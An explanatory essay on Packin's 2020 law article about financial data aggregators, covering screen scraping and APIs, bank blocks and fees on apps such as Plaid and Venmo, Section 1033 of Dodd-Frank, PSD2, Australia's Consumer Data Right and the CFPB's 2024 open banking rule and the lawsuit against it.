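# Nizan Geslevich Packin's "Show Me the (Data About the) Money!" on consumer financial data

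## The article and the path of financial data from bank to app

In *Show Me the (Data About the) Money!* (2020), the law professor Nizan Geslevich Packin asks who should control the data that banks hold about their customers. The article appeared in the *Utah Law Review* (volume 2020, issue 5, pages 1277 to 1348). It is mainly about data aggregators, companies such as Plaid and Finicity that collect customers' account data from banks and pass it to apps. Many people who use a budgeting or payment app have sent their bank records through an aggregator without knowing it. Packin wants the law to regulate these companies.

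Packin taught at Baruch College's Zicklin School of Business, in the City University of New York, when the article appeared. According to the University of Haifa, she joined the school in 2013 after practising in the banking and corporate restructuring groups of the law firm Skadden. An undated Employee Benefit News page lists her as an associate professor of law there, and Baruch now lists her as a professor. She had been writing about banking and technology for some years. She and Yafit Lev-Aretz wrote a 2016 article on whether technology companies might replace banks, and her 2019 *Forbes* headline asked who customers' financial data belongs to. She presented the Utah article at conferences from June 2019 onward and gave a 2020 *Forbes* column the same title. She has also advised regulators in the United States and Israel on open banking, which lets customers have their bank data shared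 with other service providers they choose.

### The argument

The account of Packin's argument here follows the article's abstract and later works that cite it.

Packin starts with FinTech, the technology companies that offer financial services such as budgeting, payments or loans, often through an app. These companies depend on information about consumers and their money. Banks used to guard that information closely. Customers now share it with more businesses than ever, and those businesses profit from it, often "without the consumers' actual consent". Consumer groups, scholars and lawmakers have responded by calling for consumers to control their own data, which is the idea behind open banking.

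In the United States, that idea has run into a fight over access. Citing privacy and security, banks have threatened to block technology companies and aggregators from their servers, even where the customer has agreed to the access. Packin suspects that the banks also want to keep their customers and competitive advantages, and to avoid liability for lost data or money. The technology companies look for ways around the blocks and lobby in Washington for open banking. Packin doesn't take this as a case for the technology companies. Banks can have selfish motives and still be right about the risks, which are much of the reason to regulate aggregators.

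The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) gives third parties a legal basis for access to accounts. The United States has left the matter to the market, where, Packin writes in *Show Me the (Data About the) Money!*, aggregators have become "key players without the notice of consumers". In 2018 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers, warned consumers about sharing account data with aggregators, and in 2019 the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also raised concerns. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers access to their financial account data, but Packin finds it unclear whether a company acting with the consumer's permission can rely on it.

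She therefore wants regulation to cover the aggregators' own business, including competition, informed consent and data security. Competition was a current concern because credit card companies were trying to buy the biggest aggregators. She compares top-down and bottom-up approaches to data sharing and draws on an Australian law that creates a single consumer data right. She suggests regulating aggregators as gatekeepers, in ways similar to the regulation of credit rating agencies, which grade the debt of companies and governments.

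### How account data reaches an app

A customer with a checking account at one bank and a credit card at another may want a budgeting app to show both together. In a real example from Zehner (2022), the data goes from the bank to Intuit, the aggregator, and then to Mint, a budgeting service that Intuit owned. In other cases the aggregator is a separate firm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes the rules under Section 1033, explained in a request for information in the Federal Register (2016) that many app companies hire an aggregator because customers keep accounts at a great many institutions and connecting to each one costs money.

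The older way to get the data out of the bank is screen scraping, in which software logs in to the bank's website with the customer's own password and copies the account data. The customer opens the app, chooses a bank and enters their username and password, sometimes with the answers to security questions. Julian Alcazar and Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, in a 2022 briefing on aggregators, write that under screen scraping every app company serving the customer stores these credentials. A student blog at Boston University says the customer gives them to the aggregator. Both arrangements exist, since some app companies collect the data themselves, but the customer sees only a log-in form in either case.

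The software then opens the bank's ordinary website and logs in. The bank receives a correct username and password and cannot tell whether they come from the account holder, an authorised company or a fraudster. The software copies balances, transactions, fees and interest charges, and can also reach personal details such as home address, phone number or birthday. The customer does not see this step, and neither the customer nor the bank controls how much data the software takes.

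Web pages are an unreliable source of data for a database. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described the problems in *Bank-Provided Account Aggregation Services* (2001). If a bank moves a figure to another part of the page, the collection may fail. If two websites use similar names for different quantities, the aggregator may present them as the same thing, and the customer may make a bad decision as a result.

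Once the aggregator has organized the data, it generally sends them to the app through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one company's software requests defined data from another's. The contrast between screen scraping and APIs usually refers to how the data leave the bank, so an app that relies on screen scraping may still receive its data through an API. The app then sorts the transactions into categories such as food and entertainment, shows the customer both accounts in one view, and may send an alert when spending nears the budget. At this point the bank, the aggregator and the app company may each have a copy of the records, though the customer sees only the app's display.

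With the password on file, the aggregator can log in again to refresh the data. Alcazar and Hayashi warn that deleting an app from a phone does not necessarily revoke the permission, so collection may continue without the customer's knowledge. The customer may also not know how else the stored data is used. In its Federal Register request, the CFPB cited a 2015 *Wall Street Journal* report that Yodlee, a large aggregator, sold some of its data to investment firms without publicly disclosing the sales. Yodlee maintained that nobody could identify individuals from the data.

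A bank that offers an API gives software a separate way to reach its data. As the Kansas City Fed researchers describe it, the customer authorises the app, the app requests data from the aggregator through one API, and the aggregator requests it from the bank through another. The aggregator then reformats the data, because American banks have not standardised their APIs, and sends it to the app. Large banks typically have contracts with the aggregators. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017) explains that in such a contract the bank defines which data fields it will share and obtains rights of oversight. A small bank generally relies on the company that processes its daily transactions, which adds another intermediary. The customer gets more current figures and more control over what the app receives, but the aggregator and the app company can both still keep copies of the data.

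Even when an aggregator gets data through a bank's API, it may hold the customer's password, depending on how the log-in works. Alcazar and Hayashi write that customers now give their credentials to a small number of aggregators instead of to each app company. The CFPB described a similar arrangement in 2016, in which the customer supplies the credentials and the aggregator uses them either through the bank's API or on its website. This leaves fewer copies of each password, but a few companies each hold a very large number of passwords, so a single breach could do a lot of damage. Tokenization avoids this problem by having the customer log in on the bank's own page. The bank then gives the aggregator a token, a code that gives access to specified data and that the bank can later cancel. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that aggregators and FinTech companies pointed to tokenization when they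 answered the CFPB's request.

Direct connections also existed alongside scraping before open banking. In *Data Mines and Battlefields*, a law-journal article from the industry's early years, Gladstone distinguished copying data from web pages, mostly without the bank's permission, from using a direct feed that required dedicated software. Yodlee reported for 2015 that 75 percent of the data it gathered, from over 14,500 sources, came through structured feeds. Yodlee may not have been typical, though, since its customers included financial institutions.

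The choice of method matters for Packin's argument because it determines who can block access to the data. A bank struggles to single out a scraper that looks like its own customer, but it can set terms for an API. *How Banks and Fintechs Are Jostling for Position* (Gaughan, 2026) describes major banks doing so by imposing fees and steering outside companies toward bank-aligned networks.

### Was Packin the first to write about aggregators?

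Packin describes *Show Me the (Data About the) Money!* as the first to direct attention to data aggregators. Taken literally, this is wrong, as the FINRA warning and the FDIC report she cites show. The earlier writing goes back about twenty years. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that in May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission took the view that an internet company compiling a person's online accounts counts as a financial institution under federal privacy rules.

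Much of the conflict that Packin describes was on record before most of the companies in it existed. The strongest evidence is the OCC guidance of February 2001. The agency warned that aggregators attract attackers because they store usernames and passwords in one place, and that banks may not be able to identify who is logging in. It said the rules left unclear who would bear the loss if a thief stole passwords from an aggregator and used them to move money. It also warned that an aggregator passing on data from other institutions could, in some circumstances, count as a consumer reporting agency and take on the duties of one, even if the customer had consented. In another text from that year, the OCC (2001) recalled banks' early fears of losing their place between customers and financial services, and of losing control over confidential customer information.

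Lawyers also wrote about account aggregation. Gladstone argued that personal financial information belongs to the consumer and that the law protects it best by treating it as property, which is one answer to Packin's question. Spiotto (2002), in *Financial Account Aggregation*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, examined who bears the loss when storing many passwords in one place leads to unauthorised transactions, or when a customer relies on bad or outdated account data. Aggregation also drew interest outside the United States. Liu (2020), in *Two Decades of Laws and Practice Around Screen Scraping*, cites a 2001 consultation paper in which Australia's securities regulator counted seven firms offering aggregation there.

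The CFPB's request of November 2016 comes closest to Packin's own concerns. The agency defined "account aggregators" as entities that obtain account data directly from financial institutions on behalf of the companies customers have authorised. It asked the public twenty questions, including how long aggregators store data, whether they keep collecting it after a customer stops using the product, what else they do with it, and how much of this customers understand. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers wrote an article on the subject the following year. Like Packin, they questioned whether Section 1033 covers aggregators, since Congress gave the right to "a consumer" and did not plainly extend it to an aggregator. They also reported that banks had asked the CFPB to regularly supervise larger aggregators, so even the call to regulate was not new in 2020.

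A narrower version of the claim is better supported. In 2001, "aggregation" often meant a service that a bank offered under its own brand, and the OCC was writing for banks that wanted to offer one. It knew that an outside company usually did the work, but treated that company as a supplier for the bank to manage. Spiotto wrote about liability, and Gladstone about ownership and privacy. Packin examines aggregators' relationships with banks, technology companies and consumers together, then proposes a legal "gatekeeper" model for aggregators as an industry. That combination seems new, particularly the gatekeeper model.

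Her description of aggregators as "overlooked" is also easier to defend than her use of "first". An opinion piece in The Hill cites a December 2021 survey in which 80 percent of consumers were largely unaware that apps use third parties to gather their financial data. Even the House Financial Services Committee blurred the categories in a 2021 document. It quoted the CFPB's definition of an aggregator and then gave Mint and Yodlee as examples of the same kind of service, although Mint was the app the customer saw and Yodlee also supplied data to other companies' apps. In 2022 the Kansas City Fed researchers still called the aggregators' role "not well understood" and noted that no federal agency directly supervised them. In 2023 the legal scholars Awrey and Macey complained that advocates of sharing financial data had "largely ignored the economics" behind aggregators.

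## Banks against data aggregators: who may see a customer's account

The fight over access that Packin describes became public in late 2018. *JPMorgan's clampdown on data puts Silicon Valley apps on alert*, an early 2019 Bloomberg report reprinted in American Banker, describes it partly through the experience of a small company called Cushion. Cushion's app logged in to users' bank accounts and disputed fees through a chatbot, and in just over a year it had helped users win back almost $1 million. Late in 2018, a large bank asked the founder, Paul Kesserwani, for a list of his IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet, so that it would not flag Cushion's machines as suspicious. He provided some. Weeks later the bank called again and warned that it might block Cushion's servers.

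Banks can detect a scraper by its IP addresses, because thousands of logins come from the same few machines, even if each login looks like the customer's. A bank that knows the addresses can block them all at once. Some app companies respond by masking their addresses, and the banks then look for new patterns.

JPMorgan announced in October 2018 that it had reached a data-sharing agreement with Plaid and would start blocking heavy traffic from servers it did not recognise. Earlier that year, a security upgrade at Capital One had limited Plaid's access, and customers temporarily lost the use of Venmo, the investing app Acorns and the brokerage Robinhood. Executives at several start-ups told Bloomberg that banks had threatened to blacklist them unless they accepted strict new terms.

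The clearest case came a year later, in December 2019, when customers of PNC Bank found that they could not connect their accounts to Venmo, a payment app that PayPal owns. PNC had stopped Plaid, which made the connection, from getting data such as routing information. According to PYMNTS's *US: PNC blocks Venmo* (2019), PNC told customers on Twitter that security changes might be the cause and that they could try Zelle instead. Zelle is a rival payment service, and PNC and other banks own the company behind it. About 14 percent of PNC's 6.5 million online customers, or roughly 900,000 people, used apps that relied on Plaid. Packin was already presenting her article by then, so the block cannot have prompted it, but the case is a good test of her suspicions about the banks.

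### The banks' reasons and their interests

The banks argued publicly that apps collect more data than they need, store it insecurely and sell it to others. They also said that if a hacker stole passwords from an app and emptied accounts, the app company would be liable but might not have the money to pay.

The security argument has the best support, and much of it comes from people with no stake in the banks' profits. FINRA's *Know Before You Share* (2018) warned consumers that handing over their logins could expose them to fraud, unauthorised transactions and identity theft. FINRA was especially worried that an aggregator might keep everyone's passwords or financial records in one place. It noted that many aggregators operate under limited oversight, and it told consumers to ask whether the company sells their data, how long it keeps the data, and whether it has the funds or insurance to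 cover a loss. The alert did not tell people to stop using aggregators, and it described possible harms without reporting any actual losses. Even an aggregator's chief executive, Lowell Putnam of Quovo, called the guidance "rational, reasonable" in Financial Planning's *What spurred FINRA's dire warning about data aggregators?*

The FDIC inspector general's warning about aggregators is shorter than Packin's abstract might suggest. It appears in a paragraph on the cybersecurity risks of financial technology in *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2019), a yearly list of problems for the agency. Certain banks reported that FinTech companies accounted for 20 to 40 percent of their online logins, and many banks said they could not tell whether a login came from a customer, an aggregator or a criminal. The inspector general added that a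 security failure at a FinTech company could spread into the banking system, and that bank examiners might never inspect such a company. The information about logins came from the banks themselves, but it fits what the OCC had warned about in 2001 and explains why a bank would want aggregators to identify their automated traffic.

There is some evidence for the other complaints too. At least one aggregator, Yodlee, sold data to investment firms. On excessive collection, American Banker's late-2025 report *Wells Fargo, PNC tell Trustly to stop screen scraping customer data* explains that some FinTech companies prefer scraping because it reaches data that an API would not release, whether or not the customer has agreed to share it. PNC's head of retail banking, Karen Larrimer, said in 2019 that many aggregators stored account numbers indefinitely, often without customers knowing. It is harder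 to establish how common these practices were.

Packin suspects that the banks were motivated by concern about liability and by competitive advantage. The banks openly stated their concern about liability, which partly serves customers too, since a victim needs somebody able to repay the money. The best evidence that competitive advantage played a part is PNC's recommendation of Zelle, though it doesn't prove that PNC blocked Plaid to promote Zelle. PNC also suggested that customers work with Venmo on other options, and it said that several aggregators had tried to get around its security. But the bank stood to gain from the block whatever its reason, and customers had no way to check that reason.

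Cushion's case is similar. The app cost banks fee income, which gave them an obvious motive to shut it out. The bank offered another route through a middleman it had approved, but Kesserwani feared it would stop the app from disputing fees. Only his side is on record, because he would speak only if Bloomberg didn't name the bank.

The security problem was real, but banks could address it without cutting customers off. In December 2019, the same month as the PNC block, Yodlee and JPMorgan announced an agreement that would connect JPMorgan customers to more than 1,200 apps without Yodlee storing their passwords. Lauren Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocate who wanted screen scraping to end, likewise urged companies to work out a safer method with the banks. A bank that blocks access before offering a workable API has a weaker claim to be acting for its customers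 than one that offers the API first.

The dispute over scraping continued after the largest aggregators changed their methods. PNC and TD Bank sued Plaid in 2020, accusing it of copying the look of their login pages so that customers would think they were typing their passwords into the bank's own site. Plaid settled and later signed data-sharing agreements with both banks. In October 2025 Wells Fargo sent similar complaints to Trustly, a Swedish aggregator. Trustly stopped using the bank's logo but kept scraping, according to people American Banker interviewed, even though it had called scraping a "risky practice" in a letter to the CFPB. Wells Fargo and PNC wanted Trustly to get the data through a safer option, the data-sharing company Akoya. Banks have a stake in Akoya, as they do in Zelle. Grant (2026), in *The Growing Data Battle Between Banks and Fintechs*, notes that eleven banks and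 other financial institutions own part of the company.

### How a blocked account can change a loan decision

Blocking can also affect loan applicants. Lenders use account data to assess whether an applicant can afford a loan, and Grant reports that Plaid now offers services to improve those decisions. Lenders often make these assessments with software. If the software cannot access an account, the result is a data asymmetry, meaning that one party to a financial decision has data that another lacks.

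Packin's abstract mentions that regulators have noticed how technology affects credit reporting, but it does not cover algorithms or automated lending. The example below is invented. It takes her concern about access and applies it to a kind of decision that the abstract leaves out.

Suppose a borrower earns $4,000 a month, with $2,500 deposited at Bank A and $1,500 at Bank B. She applies to an online lender for a loan with a monthly payment of $450. The lender's model divides the payment by her income and rejects anyone above 20 percent. With data from both accounts, it computes 450 ÷ 4,000, or about 11 percent, and approves the loan. If Bank A blocks the aggregator, the model receives data on only the $1,500 at Bank B, so it computes 450 ÷ 1,500, or 30 percent, and rejects her.

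Her finances and the formula are the same in both cases. An auditor would find no error in the model's arithmetic. The mistake is treating income missing from the model's data as income she does not have. A careful lender could avoid this by asking whether she has other accounts and accepting a pay slip, but that takes time, and speed is a large part of what online lenders offer.

Now suppose she asks Bank A for the same loan. Bank A sees the $2,500 in its own records, computes 18 percent and approves her. Bank A, which blocked the data, wins the customer without offering a better rate or using a better model. The "competitive advantages" in Packin's abstract could work this way in lending, even if the bank blocked the aggregator purely for security.

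Missing data makes the lending decision less accurate, which can also hurt the lender. If the hidden account showed $900 a month in repayments on another loan, the online lender might approve a borrower who could not afford the new one.

It is unclear how often this happens. The reports on PNC and Capital One describe customers who could not make payments or use investment apps, but they do not mention applicants whom lenders turned down because of a blocked account.

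### JPMorgan starts to charge

JPMorgan had earlier blocked unknown servers, and by 2025 it was setting prices for access by known ones. In his annual letter that April, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, wrote that outside companies wanted customer data "for their own purposes and profits" and should pay to reach the banking system. In July the bank sent price sheets to the aggregators. According to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025), the charges would have come to hundreds of millions of dollars, with higher prices for companies that handle payments. One person familiar with the plan said some fees would exceed a company's revenue from a transaction by as much as 1,000 percent. Steve Boms, who runs a trade group for companies that use financial data, called the plan a "punitive tax" on competitors.

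JPMorgan justified charging aggregators by citing the number of requests it received. One of its systems employees gave figures in an internal memo, which CNBC reported on 28 July 2025 and other outlets then repeated. Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg Opinion column, quotes the memo and reports that third parties made 1.89 billion requests in June, of which customers had initiated 13 percent. According to Payments Dive, Kate Prochaska, a managing director at the bank, later said publicly that it received two billion requests a month, up from one billion in 2023, and that some aggregators collected as much as 50 percent more data than the apps needed. All of these figures come from the bank, which was seeking payment from aggregators at the time.

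Some of the other 87 percent of requests may still have been useful to customers. For example, an app that warns users when they are about to overspend has to check their accounts when they are not using it. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Chase Says Most API Calls Come From FinTechs* lists the purposes of the remaining requests as improving products, preventing fraud and harvesting data for sale. Customers would probably welcome the fraud checks and object to the sales, but the published figures do not separate them.

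The doubling of monthly requests since 2023 is also weaker evidence of waste than it looks, because most of the growth seems to have come from more apps connecting rather than each app making more requests. Prochaska said that the number of apps the bank served had grown from 5,000 to 11,000 in two years, which means that monthly requests per app fell from about 200,000 to 180,000.

Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan in September 2025. By November the bank had contracts with Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, which made more than 95 percent of the data requests, according to MortgagePoint's *JPMorgan Chase, Fintechs Agree on Data Payments* (2025). A spokesman for the bank said, "The free market worked." The companies did not publish the terms, but eMarketer's *How JPMorgan’s ‘open banking’ fees are playing out* reports that the aggregators negotiated the prices down. It also cites a CNBC estimate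 that the fees could cost Plaid up to $300 million a year, which Plaid would reportedly absorb.

JPMorgan Chase has since given a much smaller number. Its 2026 policy statement, *Open banking should be built on trust*, puts the average fee at a quarter of a cent per request. At two billion requests a month, all aggregators combined would pay about $60 million a year, or roughly $2.40 for each of the 25 million customers who share their data. If the average is right, either the aggregators won a very large reduction or the early estimates were too high.

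### Is charging for access like blocking it?

Whether a fee has the same effect as a block depends on its size. A fee larger than the revenue from a transaction would end that kind of transaction as surely as a block would, and the July 2025 price sheets apparently contained some fees that large. A fee of a quarter of a cent would give the online lender in the invented example no reason to leave out Bank A's account, because the lender could look at it several times for a few cents, even after the aggregator added its own margin.

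Unlike a block, a modest fee also discourages companies from collecting data they don't need. Prochaska said that aggregators became "more judicious" once they knew they would have to pay. But a charge per request falls equally on a fraud check and on data gathered for resale, and it may fall hardest on free apps that refresh often. David Silberman, a former senior CFPB official, warned that fees could restrict access to budgeting and payment apps and so hurt lower-income customers.

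JPMorgan answers such worries by pointing out that the number of connected apps has grown by 80 percent, to more than 20,000, since the agreements began. This is good evidence that the fees have not shut apps out in large numbers. It does not show how many more there would have been without fees, or whether the companies most exposed to them are doing worse. eMarketer reports that prices differ by use, and the original price sheets set the highest fees for payment companies, which compete with the banks' own service, Zelle. The average price could be low even if the bank's direct competitors pay a high one, and nobody outside the contracts can check.

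The bank also has much the same bargaining power whether it blocks access or charges for it. A Chase customer's records are at Chase, so an aggregator cannot buy them from a cheaper supplier. Plaid is big enough to negotiate, since losing its apps would annoy many of the bank's customers. A new aggregator has no such leverage, which fits the Bloomberg column's argument that the deal strengthened the giants on both sides. JPMorgan can fairly reply that aggregators charge app companies for data they used to get free, and that secure systems cost money to run. Those points justify some fee, but they don't show that the bank should set it alone or in secret.

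One compromise would let banks charge for data requests only after a certain number of free ones. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026) reported in August that the CFPB had been considering such a rule. A sensible free allowance would cover a loan application, while aggregators would pay for constantly refreshing the data.

JPMorgan is blocking access again, this time by AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks such as paying bills for a customer. Faridi (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*, reports that Dimon announced the policy on an earnings call on 13 October 2026, citing the danger to customers and the bank. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) compares it to the fight with Plaid. The bank's security case is stronger this time, because an agent that moves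 money can do more immediate damage than an app that reads a balance. As before, the bank also has a commercial interest, because whoever runs the agent may also decide which bank's products the customer sees.

*How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, by Yang, describes smaller banks that have instead let agents in, so customers who want to use one can move their money there. Plaid's chief executive, Zach Perret, said in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Opens Door for Open Banking Data ‘Tariffs’ and Upends Aggregators* that customers had already switched banks when some banks blocked cryptocurrency apps.

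## A legal right to move one's data: the United States, the European Union and Australia

The bargaining between banks and aggregators would matter less if customers had a clear legal right to send their bank records wherever they liked. This right is a form of data portability, the ability to get one's data in usable form and move it to another provider. The nearest American equivalent is Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Packin calls "previously ignored" in *Show Me the (Data About the) Money!*

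### What Section 1033 gives the consumer

Under Section 1033, a bank "shall make available to a consumer, upon request, information" it holds about a financial product the consumer obtained from it, including records of transactions, costs and usage. The wording appears in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) in which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky froze the CFPB's open banking rule. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the exceptions: confidential commercial information, information collected to prevent fraud or money laundering, information the law requires the bank to keep confidential, and anything the bank cannot retrieve in the ordinary course of business. The statute gives credit-scoring algorithms as an example of the first. A rejected borrower can therefore request her transaction history, but not the formula the bank applied to it.

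Packin doubts whether an app company can rely on the section because it is unclear whether the company counts as a "consumer". Dodd-Frank elsewhere defines the word to mean an individual or that individual's "agent, trustee, or representative", so the question is whether a budgeting app is a "representative".

FinTech companies say they count as consumers' representatives. Their trade group, the Financial Technology Association, cites a dictionary definition of a representative as anyone who acts on behalf of another. It also notes that Section 1033 requires the CFPB to promote standard formats, including machine-readable files. That is a fair point, since few people want a machine-readable file except to give it to software.

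The banks argue that the broad definition of "consumer" doesn't apply to Section 1033, because the context shows that Congress meant individuals. Even if it does apply, they say, a "representative" must resemble the agent and the trustee listed beside it. Agents and trustees owe a duty of loyalty to the person they act for, while a company selling a service at arm's length does not.

The Kentucky court thought the banks would probably win on the meaning of "representative". It applied the rule that a word should be interpreted in light of the words around it, and noted that the legislative history mentions Section 1033 only in a Senate report about giving consumers access to "their own financial information". The argument from the surrounding words is reasonable, but the Senate report adds little, because a customer who has her records sent to an app is arguably getting access to her own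 information.

### What each reading would mean for an app

Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to track her checking account. If the app is her representative, its request counts as hers and the bank has to answer it. The bank could still insist on security checks, but it could not refuse on the grounds that the app competes with it.

If the app is not her representative, she still has a right to her own data. She could download a file from the bank and upload it to the app, but she would have to do so again the next day, when the figures were out of date. Anything more convenient would require the bank's agreement or screen scraping. The European Union's general privacy law, the GDPR, is similarly limited. It gives people a right to a portable copy of their data, but a company ordinarily has a month to respond, which is soon enough for someone closing an account but too slow for an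 overdraft alert.

There may be an option between these two even under the court's reading, because an app company that accepted a duty of loyalty to its customers might qualify as their agent. The company would then find it hard to justify selling their data or recommending whichever credit card paid it the largest commission. This would address some of Packin's concerns about consent better than a general right of access would. But few companies would probably volunteer, and an aggregator would fit the role badly because it usually works for the app company and the customer may not know it exists.

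### Who shares, who receives and who pays

Packin compares the American approach, which leaves data sharing to the market, with laws in Europe and Australia. The table also includes the rule the CFPB adopted four years after her article.

| Regime | Who must share | Who may receive | Who pays | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market approach | No clear duty to share with third parties | Companies with a contract, or those that scrape | Depends on the contract | Customer agrees to or directs the sharing |
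| EU: PSD2 | Banks and other providers of payment accounts that customers can use online | Authorised or registered providers | Banks bear the cost of access | Explicit consent, with repeated identity checks |
| Australia: Consumer Data Right | Businesses in sectors the government designates, beginning with banks | Accredited recipients | Free for the data the rules require | Express, informed, for a specific purpose and usually for up to 12 months |
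| US: 2024 rule, now frozen | Banks with at least $850 million in assets and certain nonbanks | Third parties that the consumer authorises | No fees to consumers or third parties | Authorisation that lasts one year |

The market approach does have some legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) explains that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy, generally bars a financial institution from disclosing private information to outside companies unless it has notified customers and given them a chance to opt out. If a customer consents to the disclosure or directs it, that restriction no longer applies, and the institution may share the data but doesn't have to.

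PSD2 obliges a bank to let a third party read account information or start a payment with the customer's consent, and the bank cannot require a contract first. A European bank therefore lacks the power JPMorgan used in 2025, because without requiring a contract it has no easy way to insist on a price. The technical standards under PSD2 also restrict background data collection without letting the bank set a price. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a provider may fetch data at most four times a day when the customer isn't actively asking for it.

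The directive is narrow in another way, however. It covers payment accounts, so a customer's mortgage and investments generally fall outside it.

Australia's Consumer Data Right, which Parliament created in 2019 as part of competition law, is based on the consumer rather than the account. The four largest banks began sharing customer data in July 2020. The government can extend the right to other industries, and it added energy in 2022. An accredited company that receives data, such as a FinTech lender collecting a bank's records, may also have to share comparable data that it holds.

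Packin wants a similarly broad right. Her abstract refers to a "singular consumer right" that lets all institutions connect to other data systems. In the United States, such a right would remove the doubt about Section 1033, because the law would name the outside recipient and a court would not have to decide whether "representative" covers it. It would also reduce data asymmetry in both directions. In the invented loan example, the online lender could see the income recorded at Bank A, and Bank A could see the customer's repayments to the online lender.

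### How the European and Australian laws have worked

The Australian right was very new when Packin wrote, and Australia has since tried to make it cheaper and more useful. A 2024 law lets the government extend the right to actions, such as making a payment or switching provider on the customer's instructions. Rules made in 2025 removed some banking products from the right's coverage and extended it to non-bank lenders, whose duties start in 2026.

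In Europe, the problem was more the quality of access. When the European Commission reviewed PSD2 in 2023, third parties complained of unreliable bank interfaces and obstacles in the log-in process, while banks complained of having to build interfaces they could not charge for. The rules themselves caused some of the friction. Customers originally had to prove their identity to the bank again every 90 days to keep an account connected, and the EU extended this to 180 days in 2023.

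The Commission then proposed to replace PSD2 with a new directive and a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The proposals kept basic access to payment accounts free, set stricter standards for interfaces and required banks to give customers a dashboard for seeing and withdrawing permissions. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on them in November 2025. A separate Commission proposal would extend data sharing to products such as mortgages, investments and some insurance, but would let the companies holding the data charge reasonable compensation.

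Data sharing has also grown without such laws. The Congressional Research Service reports that at least 100 million American consumers had authorised third parties to access their financial data by 2024, with no enforceable rule in place. This casts doubt on the view that a legal right is what gets people to share data, but it is less of a problem for Packin, who complained that Americans share a great deal without understanding or controlling it.

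A right to move one's data can also pressure people who would rather not move it. Once good borrowers can easily share their accounts, a lender may treat a refusal to share as a bad sign. That is a problem for a proposal that depends on consumer control.

### The 2024 rule and the lawsuit against it

The CFPB answered Packin's question in favour of third parties when it finalised its rule *Personal Financial Data Rights* in October 2024. Banks would have to build an interface through which authorised companies, including aggregators, could obtain 24 months of transactions, balances, upcoming bills, and the account and routing numbers needed to start a payment. PNC had cut off access to those numbers when it blocked Plaid in 2019.

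The rule also addressed some of the risks Packin describes. A third party could collect and use only the data "reasonably necessary" for the service the customer had requested, and it had to follow federal data security rules. But the CFPB did not ban screen scraping, and it left liability for fraud committed with shared data to existing law. The rule covered only credit cards and accounts covered by federal electronic payments law, mainly checking and savings accounts, although Section 1033 extends to all consumer financial products.

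Forcht Bank, a community bank in Kentucky, joined the Kentucky Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute in suing the CFPB on the day it finalised the rule. They disputed the meaning of "consumer" and argued that the CFPB had not considered how several parts of the rule combined to threaten security. They said banks would have to share sensitive payment data and help police the companies receiving it, with few grounds to refuse access and no protection from scraping. The Financial Technology Association replied that the CFPB had dealt with each of these issues and that grouping them did not create a new one.

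In 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB, which was the defendant in the case, told the court that its own rule was unlawful. This left the Financial Technology Association to defend it. In July, after JPMorgan had sent aggregators its price sheets, the CFPB changed course again and asked for time to rewrite the rule. In its *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), published on 22 August, the CFPB asked for comments on who can act as a consumer's representative, fees, and security and privacy protections.

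The banks still faced deadlines under the old rule. The court had moved the deadline for the largest banks from 1 April to 30 June 2026. On 29 October 2025, it barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, finding that the banks would probably succeed on both the meaning of "representative" and the security argument. According to Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB's Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*, the court also accepted that the banks could not recover their compliance spending if they later won.

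The CFPB could answer the security objection by analysing the combined risks and explaining its choices, but better analysis would not help if Section 1033 gives it no power to require sharing with ordinary app companies.

### The argument over fees

The 2024 rule banned banks from charging for access. The banks argue that Congress never said they must run an expensive service for other businesses for free, and that the statute would have to impose such a large duty clearly. According to the court, the CFPB acknowledged that compliance would cost banks up to $47 million a year. After its leadership changed, the agency also agreed with the banks on this point, and said it had earlier dismissed even reasonable fees in a "conclusory fashion".

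FinTech companies reply that "shall make available" contains no exception for customers who have not paid. They also rely on the CFPB's 2024 reasoning that banks have an incentive to restrict access through fees and that nobody had offered a workable test of a reasonable fee. Banks do have that incentive. The Congressional Research Service points out that they earn money when customers pay by card, and that shared account data makes it easier to pay straight from a bank account instead. JPMorgan and the Bank Policy Institute say that such payments may give consumers less protection than cards do, which may also be true.

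Todd Zywicki, a law professor interviewed by The Center Square, argues that the extra cost is small because banks already have to hold the information securely and share it free with the consumer. His argument is stronger on law than on cost. If an app is legally the customer's representative, charging the app looks like charging the customer for something the statute gives her. But a customer checking her balance sends the bank far fewer requests than software that refreshes it all day. The 2024 rule partly addressed this by allowing industry standards to set reasonable limits on how often third parties request data, much as Europe does.

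The dispute over fees depends partly on the dispute over who is a consumer. If app companies have no right of access under Section 1033, there is little legal basis for banning banks from charging them. If they do have that right, some fees might still be lawful, but a bank could not charge so much that it effectively denied them access.

### The position in 2026

The CFPB first planned to issue an interim rule that would take effect quickly. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026) reported in January that the agency would instead propose a rule and take public comments, a slower process. The appeal against the Kentucky decision is on hold in the meantime.

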